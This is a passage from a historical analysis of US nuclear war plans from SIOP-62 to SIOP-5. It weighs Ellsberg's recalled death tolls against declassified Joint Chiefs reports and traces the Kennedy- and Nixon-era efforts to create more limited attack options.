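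Some senior officers did object to the plan. General David Shoup, who led the Marine Corps, objected after hearing it described because it would kill Chinese people who might have no part in the war. According to Ellsberg, Shoup told General Power that it was "not the American way", and Power and the others ignored him. That spring, Army and Navy commanders also complained about the level of damage and civilian casualties in SIOP-62. The lack of any comment on the graph is weak evidence that the officers who prepared it had no misgivings, because an officer is unlikely to add his private feelings when the president asks him for a number.

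Before he saw the graph, Ellsberg had already seen stronger evidence that the forces would obey an order to attack. At Kadena air base on Okinawa in 1959, he had watched pilots rush to fighter-bombers on alert for missions with hydrogen bombs. They practised this every day and had to be ready for take-off in ten minutes.

### The report that survives

Nobody has found a copy of the graph or the table, though Ellsberg told Democracy Now! that he had kept notes and some word-for-word excerpts from secret nuclear plans. For now, the figure of 600 million rests on his memory. Burr notes that archivists have yet to process many Pentagon records from the early 1960s, so the papers may still turn up.

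Ellsberg's account has stayed consistent on the main points. In 2004, Knight Ridder's *Source of Pentagon Papers calls for more leaks* quoted the question in almost the same words he used five years later, and his later interviews repeat the 325 million and the 600 million. The story therefore did not grow with each telling, though he could have made a mistake early on and kept repeating it.

The best available check on Ellsberg's account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1961), which the government declassified in 2011. It is their 26 June reply to questions from Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was reviewing the Berlin problem for Kennedy. It concerns the same war plan as Ellsberg's graph, and Unredacted dates his estimate to only a few weeks earlier.

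| Region | Ellsberg's recollection (deaths, six months) | June 1961 report, full force (casualties, 72 hours of fallout) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 325 million, together with China | 54 percent, or about 117 million |
| China | See above | 16 percent, or about 104 million |
| Eastern Europe | About 100 million | 4 million |
| Western Europe | Up to 100 million | No estimate for US weapons |
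| Neutral neighbours | At least 100 million | No estimate |

The Chiefs gave only percentages for the Soviet Union and China, and later writers have converted them in different ways. Unredacted reported 54 percent of a Soviet population of 217 million as 108 million people. Burr's 2023 article kept the 108 million but called it "some 50 percent". Half of 217 million is about 108 million, while 54 percent is 117 million. The original document has 54 percent in both the main text and the annex, so 117 million is the better conversion. Using that figure raises the total for the two countries from Burr's 212 million to about 221 million.

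The same article carries a correction about Ellsberg's estimate. It first gave the Chiefs' total as 275 million deaths, but the editors later changed this to roughly 600 million because the lower figure did not include all the estimated deaths.

The Chiefs also did not define "casualties". Burr treats them as deaths, as did Carl Kaysen, a White House aide who used the same percentages that September. If the Chiefs included the injured, the number of deaths implied by their June figures is even further below Ellsberg's.

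*335 Million Dead* (2019), an article hosted on the National Security Archive's website, does not confirm Ellsberg's account. It takes its total from the June report, and 335 million is close to the top of Ellsberg's graph, but the report's percentages and totals come to about 225 million for the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe combined.

### How much of the gap the assumptions could explain

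About 200 million of the difference arises because the June report has no figures for what American weapons would do to Western Europe or the neutral countries. Without those regions, Ellsberg's account has roughly 425 million deaths, compared with 225 million casualties in the report. Fire doesn't help explain the remaining difference, since Ellsberg believed that the Chiefs left it out of all their estimates.

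The effect of the 72-hour cut-off depends on how the staff applied it. They may have counted everyone who would eventually die from radiation received in the first three days. If so, the cut-off would matter most far downwind, where fallout arrives later. By a standard rule of thumb, the dose rate from fallout drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. A person near a target, whose exposure begins after an hour, would receive about 70 percent of the six-month dose within 72 hours of the explosion, compared with about 30 percent where the fallout takes a day to arrive.

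If the staff instead counted only people who were dead or ill by the third day, they missed most of the radiation deaths, which take weeks. In the 1958 net evaluation, deaths in the bloc nearly tripled between the first day and the thirtieth.

Yet Ellsberg's graph implies relatively few late deaths. If 275 million people would have died within hours, only 50 million more would have died over the next six months, and the June total was already about 55 million too low at 72 hours. He was less exact in his interview with The Real News Network, where he said 275 million would die "within weeks". If that version is right, the 72-hour cut-off could account for much more of the difference.

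The June report also assumed a "60 percent shielding factor". This probably means people received 40 percent of the outdoor dose, about what they would get inside a wooden house. If the staff assumed for the earlier graph that everyone was outdoors, they would have used doses two and a half times as high.

These assumptions have their greatest effect in rural China. The June percentages imply that about one Chinese person in six lived in a city, and that 9 percent of the remaining 540 million or so would become casualties. Raising that 9 percent to 28 percent would add more than 100 million people, enough on its own to bring the total in the two countries to Ellsberg's 325 million.

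The June report also left out some weapons because it covered only forces committed to the SIOP, while Ellsberg had asked about the Chiefs' plans for general war as a whole. He estimated that more than a thousand shorter-range aircraft with hydrogen bombs were within reach of Russia and China. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), the White House memorandum in which Kaysen used the June figures, lists only about 560 fighters and carrier aircraft in SIOP-62. Regional commanders would have controlled the rest.

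The Chiefs may not have counted even all of the SIOP's own weapons. They based their casualty figures on at least one weapon reaching each aim point. According to Kaysen's memorandum, the full force carried 3,423 weapons for 1,077 aim points, and the average weapon had a 57 percent chance of arriving, which would mean about 1,940 explosions. If the staff counted only one explosion at each aim point, they left out more than 40 percent of the total. A second bomb on a ruined city kills few more people by blast, but it can add a great deal of fallout.

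Together, the time limit, the shielding and the missing weapons could plausibly account for the whole difference for the Soviet Union and China, but they are a much less convincing explanation for Eastern Europe.

### The hundred million in Eastern Europe

The Joint Chiefs expected 4,004,000 casualties in six Eastern European countries, 2.6 million of them in Poland. They described these casualties as incidental to attacks on military targets, mainly about 165 airfields, and put them at about 4 percent of the population. That implies a total population of about 100 million, nearly all of whom would have had to die for Ellsberg's figure to be right.

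The June number is probably too low. Ellsberg told Democracy Now! that the plan also called for strikes on Eastern European air defences, most of them near cities, and on transport and communications. Kaysen gives this some support in his memorandum, where he notes that the Chiefs' target list omitted 835 air defence installations across the whole bloc. In a war that began in Germany, many of the shorter-range weapons outside the SIOP would presumably have fallen on Eastern Europe too. Removing the shielding and extending the count to six months would multiply the fallout dose by 3.5 to 8, depending on how soon the dust arrived. Deaths do not rise exactly in proportion to dose, but if they did, the highest multiple would give only about 32 million.

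So tens of millions of deaths are conceivable, but 100 million is very hard to reach. That figure matches the region's population so closely that it may have been a count of the people exposed to fallout. Either the staff or Ellsberg could have mistaken it for a count of deaths, though without the table this is only a guess.

His figures for Western Europe and the neutral countries, up to 200 million deaths in total, are hard to reconcile with the fallout constraint. SIOP-62 had supposedly met that constraint at the chosen check points. Perhaps there were too few check points, weapons outside the SIOP broke the limits, or the estimate was wrong.

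### Memories and documents

The June report estimated casualties at about 23 percent of the population of the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, close to the 21 percent dead in the 1958 net evaluation. The briefing Kennedy received in July 1961, excerpts of which the National Security Archive published, gave a lower toll, but in its scenario American forces retaliated with only what they had left.

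Ellsberg's figures imply that about 44 percent of the same population would die, and the charts in Rubel's memoir imply a similar share in the Soviet Union and China from fallout alone. The documents roughly agree with one another, and so do the two men's memories. One explanation is that planners kept long-run fallout charts, which assumed little shelter, alongside the more conservative tables that went into the June report. If so, Ellsberg's account of the Soviet Union and China is broadly right.

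The details of these accounts are less reliable. The speaker in Rubel's account gives the Soviet population as 175 million, some 40 million below the figure Burr uses. In his interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg says Shoup objected to 100 million Chinese deaths, but the chart in Ellsberg's own book shows 300 million. He also says in the interview that fallout would essentially wipe out the neutral countries, including India. India alone had more than 400 million people, so 100 million deaths across all the neutral countries could not have wiped them out.

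It is also possible that the Joint Staff improvised, as Ellsberg had predicted, but guessed too high rather than too low. A straight line between two round numbers, followed by three figures of 100 million each, looks like a rough estimate made in a week, though Ellsberg could equally have rounded the numbers himself. If the staff did improvise, their quick reply showed less knowledge of the plan's effects than he supposed.

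## The attempt to make the war plan less destructive, 1961 to 1962

Some of the first written objections to SIOP-62's death toll came from inside the armed forces. A week after approving the plan in December 1960, the Joint Chiefs asked the services and the regional commanders how to improve the next one. According to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), the Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and the Pacific all replied with complaints about the high level of damage and "population casualties".

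The four wanted planners to count fire and radiation as well as blast, which would reduce the number of weapons each target needed. They also objected to the high assurance of delivery, which led planners to assign several weapons to many targets. National policy required an assurance of at least 75 percent, and SIOP-62 averaged 85 percent.

Admirals held both regional commands, so three of the four complaints came from the Navy or its officers. The high estimated death toll also helped the Navy in its dispute with the Air Force over bombers. None of the recommendations in the history sets a limit on deaths in the Soviet Union or China.

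General Power agreed that some planning factors needed review, but he told the Joint Chiefs in February 1961 that the existing guidance was adequate for SIOP-63. In July he offered to use it if no new guidance arrived by 1 August. The Atlantic and Pacific representatives in Omaha protested that his staff's methods had hardly changed and called the requirements of SIOP-62 "unrealistic". The Atlantic representative wanted the smallest target list that would satisfy national policy, and a reserve force that would wait until someone had assessed the first attack.

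Power did give way on some of the pessimistic assumptions that raised the number of weapons per target. SIOP-62 had assumed that a bomber ran a 1 percent risk of loss for every 100 nautical miles of unknown defences, and another 1 percent for every 100 nautical miles at low level, because it might hit something. Over the objections of SAC's own representative, Power halved the first figure and dropped the second. For a bomber flying 1,000 nautical miles at low level through unknown defences, these changes raised the estimated chance of getting through from about 80 percent to 95 percent. But the officers were arguing about how well American aircraft would perform, and Soviet deaths do not appear in the record of their disagreement.

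### General Power stops the war games

Three days after the Joint Chiefs approved SIOP-62, Power ordered his staff to test it in a war game. In one version, two teams of officers played against each other, and the other was a computer simulation. The work was well along in early August 1961, when the Navy sent the results of its own simulation of the plan to Omaha.

The history does not give the Navy's conclusions, only Power's opinion that they rested on unrealistic assumptions. He formally complained about security, because civilian organisations had taken part in the Navy's game and learned about the weaknesses and tactics of American forces. Power stopped all the team games in Omaha, had the material destroyed, and asked the Joint Chiefs to make other commands stop any games that involved SAC's forces.

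The Navy was confident that no secrets had escaped. As a compromise, the Joint Chiefs barred civilian contractors from games of current plans but let commanders go on evaluating the parts that concerned them. In November a new war-gaming group under the Joint Chiefs asked the target planning staff in Omaha for its material, to study what each side could still do after a nuclear exchange. The staff replied that the material no longer existed. The computer work did produce two reports on how many American bombers and missiles an enemy might destroy before launch.

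Power may have been sincere about security, since contractors had seen sensitive information. But they had seen it in the Navy's game, which seems a weak reason for him to destroy his own staff's work. The destruction left the planners without their most ambitious test of SIOP-62 just as they were about to write its successor.

### What McNamara's office asked for

In May 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric sent the Joint Chiefs the guidance that Ellsberg had drafted. In it he asked for ways to hold back a reserve, avoid cities and government centres, and spare one or more countries of the Soviet bloc. The SAC history misdates the guidance to May 1962.

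The commanders answered that they favoured flexibility but did not yet have the forces for it. Any bomber or missile that might not survive a Soviet attack had to be launched early, which made it hard to keep weapons in reserve. Until the forces were less vulnerable, they said, targets would have to be chosen by military necessity, and the forces could not yet avoid "non-military centers and population".

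Ellsberg's guidance drew on a new draft of the government's basic national security policy. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* describes possible opposition among the Joint Chiefs to "managing" a war to limit casualties. The Chiefs wrote a rival draft and warned in one paper that an "overly inhibited" policy could weaken "the offensive spirit". McNamara reportedly decided that finishing the policy was not worth six to eight weeks of argument inside the Pentagon.

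### Kaysen's small first strike

That summer a war over Berlin seemed possible within months. American plans called for increasingly large ground attacks to reopen the route to West Berlin. If those failed, the next step was SIOP-62. Carl Kaysen, the White House aide who used the Joint Chiefs' June casualty figures, was a Harvard economist who had helped choose bombing targets in Germany during the Second World War.

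In his White House memorandum of 5 September, Kaysen noted that the alert force alone would kill 37 percent of the Soviet population and the full force 54 percent. He thought both figures were probably too low because they covered only 72 hours. He asked whether a nuclear attack on this scale was an appropriate next step after the defeat of a three-division attack into East Germany, and whether the president would be ready to order it. The nuclear attack was also so large that the Soviets were bound to notice it coming and fire back, probably at American and European cities.

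Kaysen used the death toll to argue that the plan was unusable. He also objected to the idea that the side losing the smaller share of its people would have won, which also appeared in the net evaluations.

With Harry Rowen, one of McNamara's senior staff, he sketched a much smaller attack on the forces that could reach the United States. The calculation went as follows:

- The Soviets had 46 home bases for long-range bombers, 26 staging bases and 16 aim points at missile sites, which makes 88.
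- The staging bases could wait an hour, leaving 62 aim points for the first wave.
- Of these, 42 lay close enough together in pairs for one bomber to hit two, so 41 bombers would be enough.
- If a quarter failed on the way, the attack needed 55.

The bombers would fly in low at many points and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of one another. All the weapons would burst in the air to limit fallout. Kaysen estimated that this first raid would kill fewer than a million people, and probably not much more than 500,000. That is less than one percent of the roughly 117 million Soviet casualties expected from the full SIOP.

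His figure covers only the first raid, not the attacks on the staging bases an hour later or on the shorter-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, for which he listed 25 aim points. He also assumed no gross bombing errors. Kaysen called it a "back of the envelope calculation" in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, an interview 25 years later.

Kaysen was more cautious about what would happen to Americans. He estimated that between 5 and 13 million would die if only a few megatons reached cities, because a handful of large weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago. "In thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill," the memorandum says. He hoped the Soviets would hold their fire if the United States spared their cities but kept a large force ready to destroy them.

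The memorandum came with a draft order for the president or his military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, to send. The order requested alternative plans, each with estimates of casualties in the Soviet Union and the rest of its bloc, the United States, and allied countries, under different assumptions about shelter and Soviet retaliation. If Kennedy had sent it, planners would have had to compare plans by how many people each would kill. Nothing in the surviving record suggests that he sent it.

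The interviewer told Kaysen that two of his White House colleagues, Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen and the aide Marcus Raskin, had been quite critical of the whole exercise. Kaysen granted that having a plan might make a president more likely to use it, but he thought that having only an enormous plan might make an enormous strike more likely. He said he had wanted to see what a small strike would look like but had not thought it a good idea to carry one out. By the time of the interview, he was no longer sure that the question had a sensible answer.

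Kaysen recalled that McNamara had his staff refine the calculation. The result may be *Consequences of Thermonuclear War Under Various Conditions of Outbreak* (1961), a draft memorandum for the president dated 28 October. It estimates that after a well-executed American surprise attack, the surviving Soviet forces could kill 9 million Americans and 35 million people in Western Europe. If the Soviets were already on alert, the totals would rise to 47 million and 64 million.

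The higher figures fit Kaysen's plan better, because his draft order told planners to assume that both sides' forces were already on high alert, as they probably would have been after a battle in Germany. A strike intended to be less destructive than SIOP-62 could therefore have ended with more than 100 million deaths in the countries it was meant to defend. The October draft still judged an American first strike "clearly preferred" to a successful Soviet one, which it estimated could kill 90 to 115 million Americans if followed by attacks on cities.

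### The September briefing and the president's questions

Taylor passed Kaysen's memorandum to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on 6 September. Two days later an officer on the Joint Chiefs' staff wrote a short note about Kaysen, reporting that he was in the White House on a "presumably temporary basis" but was said to have considerable influence.

The text of Kennedy's briefing on SIOP-62, dated 13 September, does not mention Kaysen but addresses several of his arguments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the president that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". Its 14 options were different amounts of preparation time, from none to 14 hours or more. He could order the forces not to attack cities, but he would be accepting "grave risks", because later attacks depended on the results of earlier ones and planners could not quickly rework the plan once the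 order had gone out.

The briefing also cited expected casualties as a reason not to spare cities. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, but many were near cities or would produce fallout if struck. The briefing argued that casualties would be "many millions" even without direct attacks on cities, so leaving cities out had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

Kaysen and the Joint Chiefs could both have been right about the casualty numbers, because they disagreed about how much of the Soviet military the United States had to destroy. An attack on 800 military targets would kill millions even if no weapon was aimed at a city, while a raid on fewer than 88 targets, with every weapon exploding in the air, might kill far fewer. The Joint Chiefs had taken their target list as given, and with that list the humanitarian case for sparing cities did look weak.

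*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* contains President Kennedy's questions for Power. Kennedy wanted to know whether he could leave whole areas out of the attack, whether he could stop it if the enemy surrendered, and what would happen after a false alarm. He also asked whether Power could prevent the other weapons assigned to a target from "inflicting redundant destruction" if the first one worked.

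None of the legible questions in the published text is about how many people would die. Officials censored parts of the text, but Burr later obtained the full version. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) reports that Kennedy asked about excluding cities, government control centres, China and the satellite countries. An answer to any of these questions would have affected the death toll, but the notes attached to them present them as a way to test the plan's "alleged weaknesses", nearly all of which concern control.

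The only surviving record of Kennedy's meeting with Power on 20 September is brief and contains little about the questions. Power doubted intelligence estimates that the Soviets had only about 20 launch pads for long-range missiles. He advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable and the United States had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. Kennedy did not comment on this advice but asked his advisers to find out how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles.

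Lemnitzer answered Kaysen's criticisms on 11 October. He thought SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence" and said that the next plan would be more flexible. Burr reads the reply as a tacit rejection of the small strike, which left Kennedy with no military alternative to SIOP-62. It is not known whether Taylor told Kennedy.

In January 1962, Kennedy returned to one part of the plan and asked the Joint Chiefs for details about Poland. Unredacted suggests that Lemnitzer's answer probably included a casualty estimate. The government had not declassified it by 2011.

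### Three tasks and five options

New guidance for SIOP-63 reached Omaha on 30 October 1961, three months later than the planners had wanted. It divided the single attack of SIOP-62 into three tasks. The first was to destroy the nuclear forces of the Soviet Union and its allies. The second added other military targets outside major cities, such as tactical airfields and transport. The third covered government control centres, selected industry and military targets inside cities.

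The president could combine these tasks in five ways:

| Option | Circumstances | Attacked at once | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | American preemption | Nuclear forces | Other military targets and cities |
| II | American preemption | Nuclear forces and other military targets | Cities |
| III | Warning that a Soviet attack is under way | Nuclear forces | Other military targets and cities |
| IV | The same | Nuclear forces and other military targets | Cities |
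| V | The same | Everything | Nothing |

Under the first four options, the opening attack would not deliberately strike cities. Planners also had orders to minimise harm to people and industry in the first two tasks, and under every option the president could exclude China or any satellite country from attack. SIOP-62 had offered some of this, but its guidance had not called for it. The new plan therefore included restraint, and a president who used it could have spared a very large number of people.

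The guidance still favoured the largest attack, Option V. If two options needed the same forces, planners were to give Option V priority. They were to provide last for Option III, which Lemnitzer doubted anyone would ever use. The guidance required a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to nuclear bases and other priority targets. Planners also had to leave enough forces for the third task to do "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. They could exceed the required damage on certain targets if they had weapons to spare.

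The force did not shrink either. According to Kaysen's memorandum, SIOP-62 had 3,423 weapons. SIOP-63 began in August 1962 with 3,419, not counting the NATO forces coordinated with the plan, and the planners expected 3,711 by December. There were too few missiles to keep any as a protected reserve. About 80 weapons were aimed at the greater Moscow area, according to a later memoir cited by Burr.

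Even the restraint in the plan depended on communications that might fail. Strategic Air Command's historians counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action, but thought a nuclear attack would probably cripple or destroy the central control needed to choose among them. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, deputy director of the target planning staff for much of the work, preferred to trust the commander at the scene to do his best with what he had.

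### Fallout limits that the planners could not meet

The fallout constraint was the only part of the guidance that set a limit on harm to people. For SIOP-62, planners had calculated doses as if only the largest weapon assigned to each aim point exploded there. By that calculation the plan stayed within the limits, but only because planners switched many weapons from ground bursts to air bursts. Power, the Atlantic and Pacific commanders, and all three services agreed that the calculation needed more work.

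The new guidance required planners to add up the fallout from successive weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit at a monitoring point in Finland is 100 units, and that each of three weapons aimed at a nearby base would add 40 units at that point. Counting only one weapon gives 40 units, which is within the limit, but if all three explode, the total is 120. Under the new method, a plan could therefore exceed the limit even if the fallout it would produce had not increased.

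Planners responded by choosing smaller weapons, raising the height of bursts, and changing tactics and delivery vehicles. In May 1962 the calculated radiation doses at some monitoring points were still too high. After reducing yields and raising bursts as far as they could, planners looked into withholding some strikes and cutting others below the planned level. Even then, the plan exceeded the limits under some conditions, but censors have removed the places and amounts. The calculation ignored any Soviet weapons that might explode near the same points.

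The Joint Chiefs approved SIOP-63 on 19 June anyway. The limits had changed how weapons would explode, but they did not delay the plan. The Chiefs told the planners to keep looking for ways to comply while their own staff re-examined the limits. Burr suspects that the limits conflicted with the damage planners had to achieve and that damage took priority. The approval is consistent with this, but the deletions make it impossible to confirm.

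Burr's commentary makes two errors about SIOP-62. He writes that the plan had no constraints policy, but Kennedy's briefing describes one and the SAC history explains how planners applied it. He also lists the breach of the dosage limits among the findings about SIOP-62, but the phrase he quotes comes from the history of SIOP-63, which reports that SIOP-62 stayed within its limits.

The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the limits in the satellite countries were meant to avoid alienating potentially friendly people, whom they assumed "to be not responsible for the acts of their governments". They did not extend this assumption to Soviet citizens, who had no more say in their government than Poles did. Soviet civilians downwind would still have benefited whenever planners raised the height of a burst to protect Finland from fallout, but people close to the target might not have, because the blast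 would have covered a wider area.

### Fifty million Americans

McNamara used a death toll more successfully in November 1962, when he rejected the Air Force's proposed first-strike force. According to Burr, he estimated that roughly 50 million Americans would die in a 1968 war if the Soviets fired about 100 surviving long-range missiles at cities. The estimate counted only direct deaths and assumed that Americans had protection from fallout. McNamara did not consider that level of damage "acceptable", and Kennedy let his recommendation stand.

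The figure did not persuade the Joint Chiefs to give up on striking first. In the reply printed by the Office of the Historian, they agreed that a full first-strike capability was not feasible, and said that neither they nor the Air Force had recommended one. They pointed out that McNamara had left out part of an Air Force statement. In the full version, the Air Force sought to limit damage to levels acceptable "in light of the circumstances and the alternatives available". The Chiefs considered a lesser first-strike capability "both feasible and desirable". They said it was meant to leave the United States with a relative advantage after the war, and that without it the country would have to match Soviet strength in conventional forces too.

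McNamara and the Joint Chiefs could both accept the estimate of 50 million American deaths and still disagree about what it implied. McNamara thought it ruled out the force. The Joint Chiefs wanted to compare it with what would happen if the United States could not strike first, which might be the loss of Europe or a Soviet attack that killed even more Americans.

McNamara probably did not make up his mind because of this estimate either. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 2* summarised his recommendations for the following year's budget in the autumn of 1961. By then he had already rejected both a "full first strike capability" and the opposite extreme of "minimum deterrence". He made the same argument in 1963 with a new estimate. According to a comment published by the State Department, even 1,950 Minuteman missiles and $80 billion of defences could not keep American casualties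 below about 30 million.

McNamara also bought more missiles than some of his colleagues thought the death tolls justified. His analysts plotted damage to Soviet people and industry against the number of American weapons, and looked for the point where extra weapons added little. Kaysen and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought the resulting request for 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 36 Polaris submarines was about twice as large as it should have been. Kaysen attributed the excess partly to politics. Kennedy had campaigned on a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, and the Air Force was asking for perhaps as many as 10,000. Kennedy accepted McNamara's figures, which were restrained compared with the Air Force's request but still meant building a great many missiles.

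### Death tolls or the search for flexibility

The best evidence that casualty estimates changed the war plan comes from its first critics, the Army and Navy, who objected to population casualties within months of SIOP-62's approval. Burr also writes that the prospect of an unimaginably catastrophic attack moved Kaysen. It is hard to imagine the administration going to so much trouble over an inflexible plan that killed only a few thousand people, so in that sense the scale of the deaths was always part of the case for flexibility.

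But the detailed figures seem to have come too late to start the change. By May 1961 Gilpatric had asked for options that avoided cities, and in July the Joint Chiefs were already preparing new guidance. Kaysen's memorandum and Kennedy's briefing did not come until September. The guidance is dated 27 October, so the memorandum and the president's questions may have affected its final wording, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

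The administration wanted to spare Soviet cities in large part to protect American ones. McNamara argued that if American retaliation was selective, the Soviets would have an incentive to leave cities alone in their first strike. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) estimated that after an American surprise attack, Soviet retaliation against cities would kill 62 million Americans. If the Soviets aimed at military targets instead, using ground bursts, 26 million would die.

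The same table partly supports what the Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy about humanitarian measures. An American first strike on cities and military targets would kill 70 million Soviet people. Leaving out the cities reduced this only to 55 million if the weapons burst on the ground, but to 25 million if the weapons used on unprotected military targets burst in the air. Planners who wanted to save Soviet lives therefore had to choose the height of the bursts as well as the targets. These preliminary figures date from February 1962, almost four months after the guidance, so they cannot have prompted it.

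The guidance set a limit on fallout in neighbouring countries but none on deaths in the Soviet Union or China. It probably would have set one if reducing deaths had been the main purpose. The declassified history also gives no death toll for SIOP-63 and no comparison with SIOP-62, a strange omission if anyone judged the new plan by how many fewer people it would kill. The historians called the new plan's flexibility the Kennedy administration's most significant contribution to nuclear strategy up to then.

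The search for flexibility therefore explains SIOP-63 better than the casualty estimates do, and the plan's supporters mainly used the estimates as an argument for it. McNamara accepted the plan without revision and praised Power and his staff. According to Burr, McNamara later explained that in a crisis he could have "cut back on the strike options" to keep an attack to the right scale. He left the plan for the full attack largely as it was.

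## Nixon's search for smaller attacks and the Senate dispute over their death tolls, 1969 to 1975

On 27 January 1969, a week after taking office, Richard Nixon went to the Pentagon for a briefing on SIOP-4, a revision of the five-option plan that Kennedy's officials had introduced as SIOP-63. A member of the National Security Council staff described Nixon as "appalled", according to Burr in *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*. In 1971, the smallest option would still have used about 3,200 weapons, roughly three quarters of the 4,200 or so in the largest, according to Burr (2005) in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*.

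The best evidence that the deaths themselves troubled Nixon comes from his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. On 11 May 1969 Nixon took part in an exercise while flying back from Florida in the airborne command post, a converted airliner from which a president could direct a nuclear war. Haldeman wrote in his diary that Nixon asked many questions about the "kill results" and was worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths". The following February, Nixon publicly asked whether a president should be left with "the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians". But he did little to push for change. At a meeting in July 1970 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, urged him to reform what Kissinger called the "horror strategy", but Nixon showed little interest in ordering a study.

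Most of the pressure for smaller attacks came from Kissinger, who had argued for limited nuclear war in a 1957 book. The casualty estimates could not have given him the idea, but he used them to argue for it. In 1969 he asked officials how anyone could rationally decide to kill so many people. (Burr gives the number as 180 million in one article and 80 million in the other, apparently for the same remark.) In August 1973 he said that having no option but to kill 80 million people was "the height of immorality".

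Kissinger also wanted nuclear threats that an enemy would believe, which sometimes led him to favor larger attacks. In a 1974 Pentagon memorandum quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*, he complained that many of the proposed options were too timid and said that "too mild a nuclear option is likely to convince the enemy to persevere." The Federation presents this as a doubt he overcame before recommending the new policy to Nixon, but he probably raised it afterward. He had been asking for smaller attacks since 1969, and the State Department's collection prints the complaint after the recommendation. He would have had little reason to complain if he had mainly wanted fewer deaths.

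### Five years to a directive

The Joint Chiefs thought small attacks were dangerous. They argued, as they had in 1961, that the parts of the SIOP depended on one another. If the United States struck only a few missile bases, the Soviets might fire their most vulnerable weapons before losing them and destroy American forces that the rest of the plan needed. R. Jack Smith of the CIA doubted that the Soviets would respond to a small attack with restraint, telling Kissinger that "once nuclear weapons start landing, the response is likely to be irrational."

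Kissinger also had trouble finding out what was in the plan. He visited Strategic Air Command in March 1970, and its commander, General Bruce Holloway, later reported that the briefers had deliberately left out certain aspects of the SIOP.

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird finally ordered a review of targeting in early 1972. Burr attributes the order to pressure from the White House and to a coming treaty with the Soviet Union that would restrict anti-missile defences. The United States was deploying thousands of multiple warheads as a hedge against those defences, and the warheads would now need other targets. Burr does not give casualty estimates as a reason for the review.

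The review panel, led by the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, proposed a range of attacks. Limited nuclear options would use a few weapons to gain a local advantage or to signal that all-out war was close. Selective and regional attacks would be larger, and major attacks, which were essentially the existing SIOP, would be the largest. The panel also proposed aiming the major attacks at whatever the Soviet Union would need in order to recover after a war.

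Some officials who reviewed the panel's work in 1973 pointed out that no one could strike political leaders or war industry without hitting the people living nearby. They expected critics to call the policy a "cynical attempt to rationalize what we would actually do in a massive attack". Winston Lord, one of Kissinger's closest advisers, warned in a paper that the policy came close to treating nuclear weapons as routine. Kissinger called the paper good but disagreed with much of it.

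Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 on 17 January 1974. It directed planners to prepare a wide range of limited options that would show an enemy both the seriousness of the situation and a "desire to exercise restraint". Burr attributes Nixon's search for alternatives to the huge casualty estimates and the scale of the planned strikes. Haldeman's diary supports Burr's account of Nixon's mood in 1969. The estimates mattered much less over the next five years, when Kissinger's wish for usable threats and the Pentagon's surplus of warheads did more to advance the planning.

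### What Omaha produced

James Schlesinger, defense secretary since 1973, signed detailed guidance for the planners in April 1974. As Burr describes it, the guidance set requirements for the larger attacks but discussed limited options only in general terms. The major attacks had to do moderate damage to about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese industry that could support a war. For some targets the required probability of damage was 90 percent or more, and the damage calculation still left out fire.

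These requirements kept the numbers high because planners had to assign more than one weapon to some targets, as in SIOP-62. General John Meyer, Holloway's successor at Strategic Air Command, had already said in 1973 that he doubted the Soviets would see any attack of more than a few missiles as limited.

The planners also had little reason to hurry. Some military officers questioned whether limited options made sense or whether civilians should be involved in targeting at all. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, adds that the target planning staff worked in Nebraska, far from the civilians who issued the guidance, and that no civilian office checked whether the plan followed it.

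By mid-1975 Kissinger had lost patience. "The SIOP is still the same," he told a group of arms control experts. The new plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976 and consisted mainly of large attacks. Deep cuts in the target list and options with only a few weapons came later.

### Schlesinger's low numbers

The public argument was instead about how many Americans a limited Soviet attack would kill. In *Strategic Forces*, his annual report to Congress, Schlesinger (1974) argued that the country needed options "other than suicide or surrender". One use for them was to answer a Soviet attack that hit military targets but caused "relatively few civilian casualties". His case therefore depended partly on whether such an attack was possible. If striking American missile silos would kill many millions of people, the Soviets could hardly expect a president to treat the attack as limited.

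On 4 March 1974, members of a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee asked Schlesinger what he meant by "relatively few". He said he meant 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000 casualties. Daugherty and colleagues reviewed the hearing records and found that he never explained where these numbers came from.

The senators called him back on 11 September. This time he said that deaths would be "on the order of a million" in an attack on the missile silos and "on the order of 500,000" in an attack on the bomber bases. He compared these with the 95 to 100 million Americans who he believed would die in an all-out attack. *The Short-term Consequences of Nuclear War for Civilians* (Duffield and von Hippel, 1984) lists the individual calculations as 800,000 deaths for the silos, 300,000 for 46 bomber and tanker bases and 250,000 for four naval bases.

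So the official figure had risen about fortyfold in six months, before any outside reviewer had looked at it. Schlesinger may have had a much smaller attack in mind in March, but the senators learned of the increase just by asking for a full briefing.

### What the reviewers challenged

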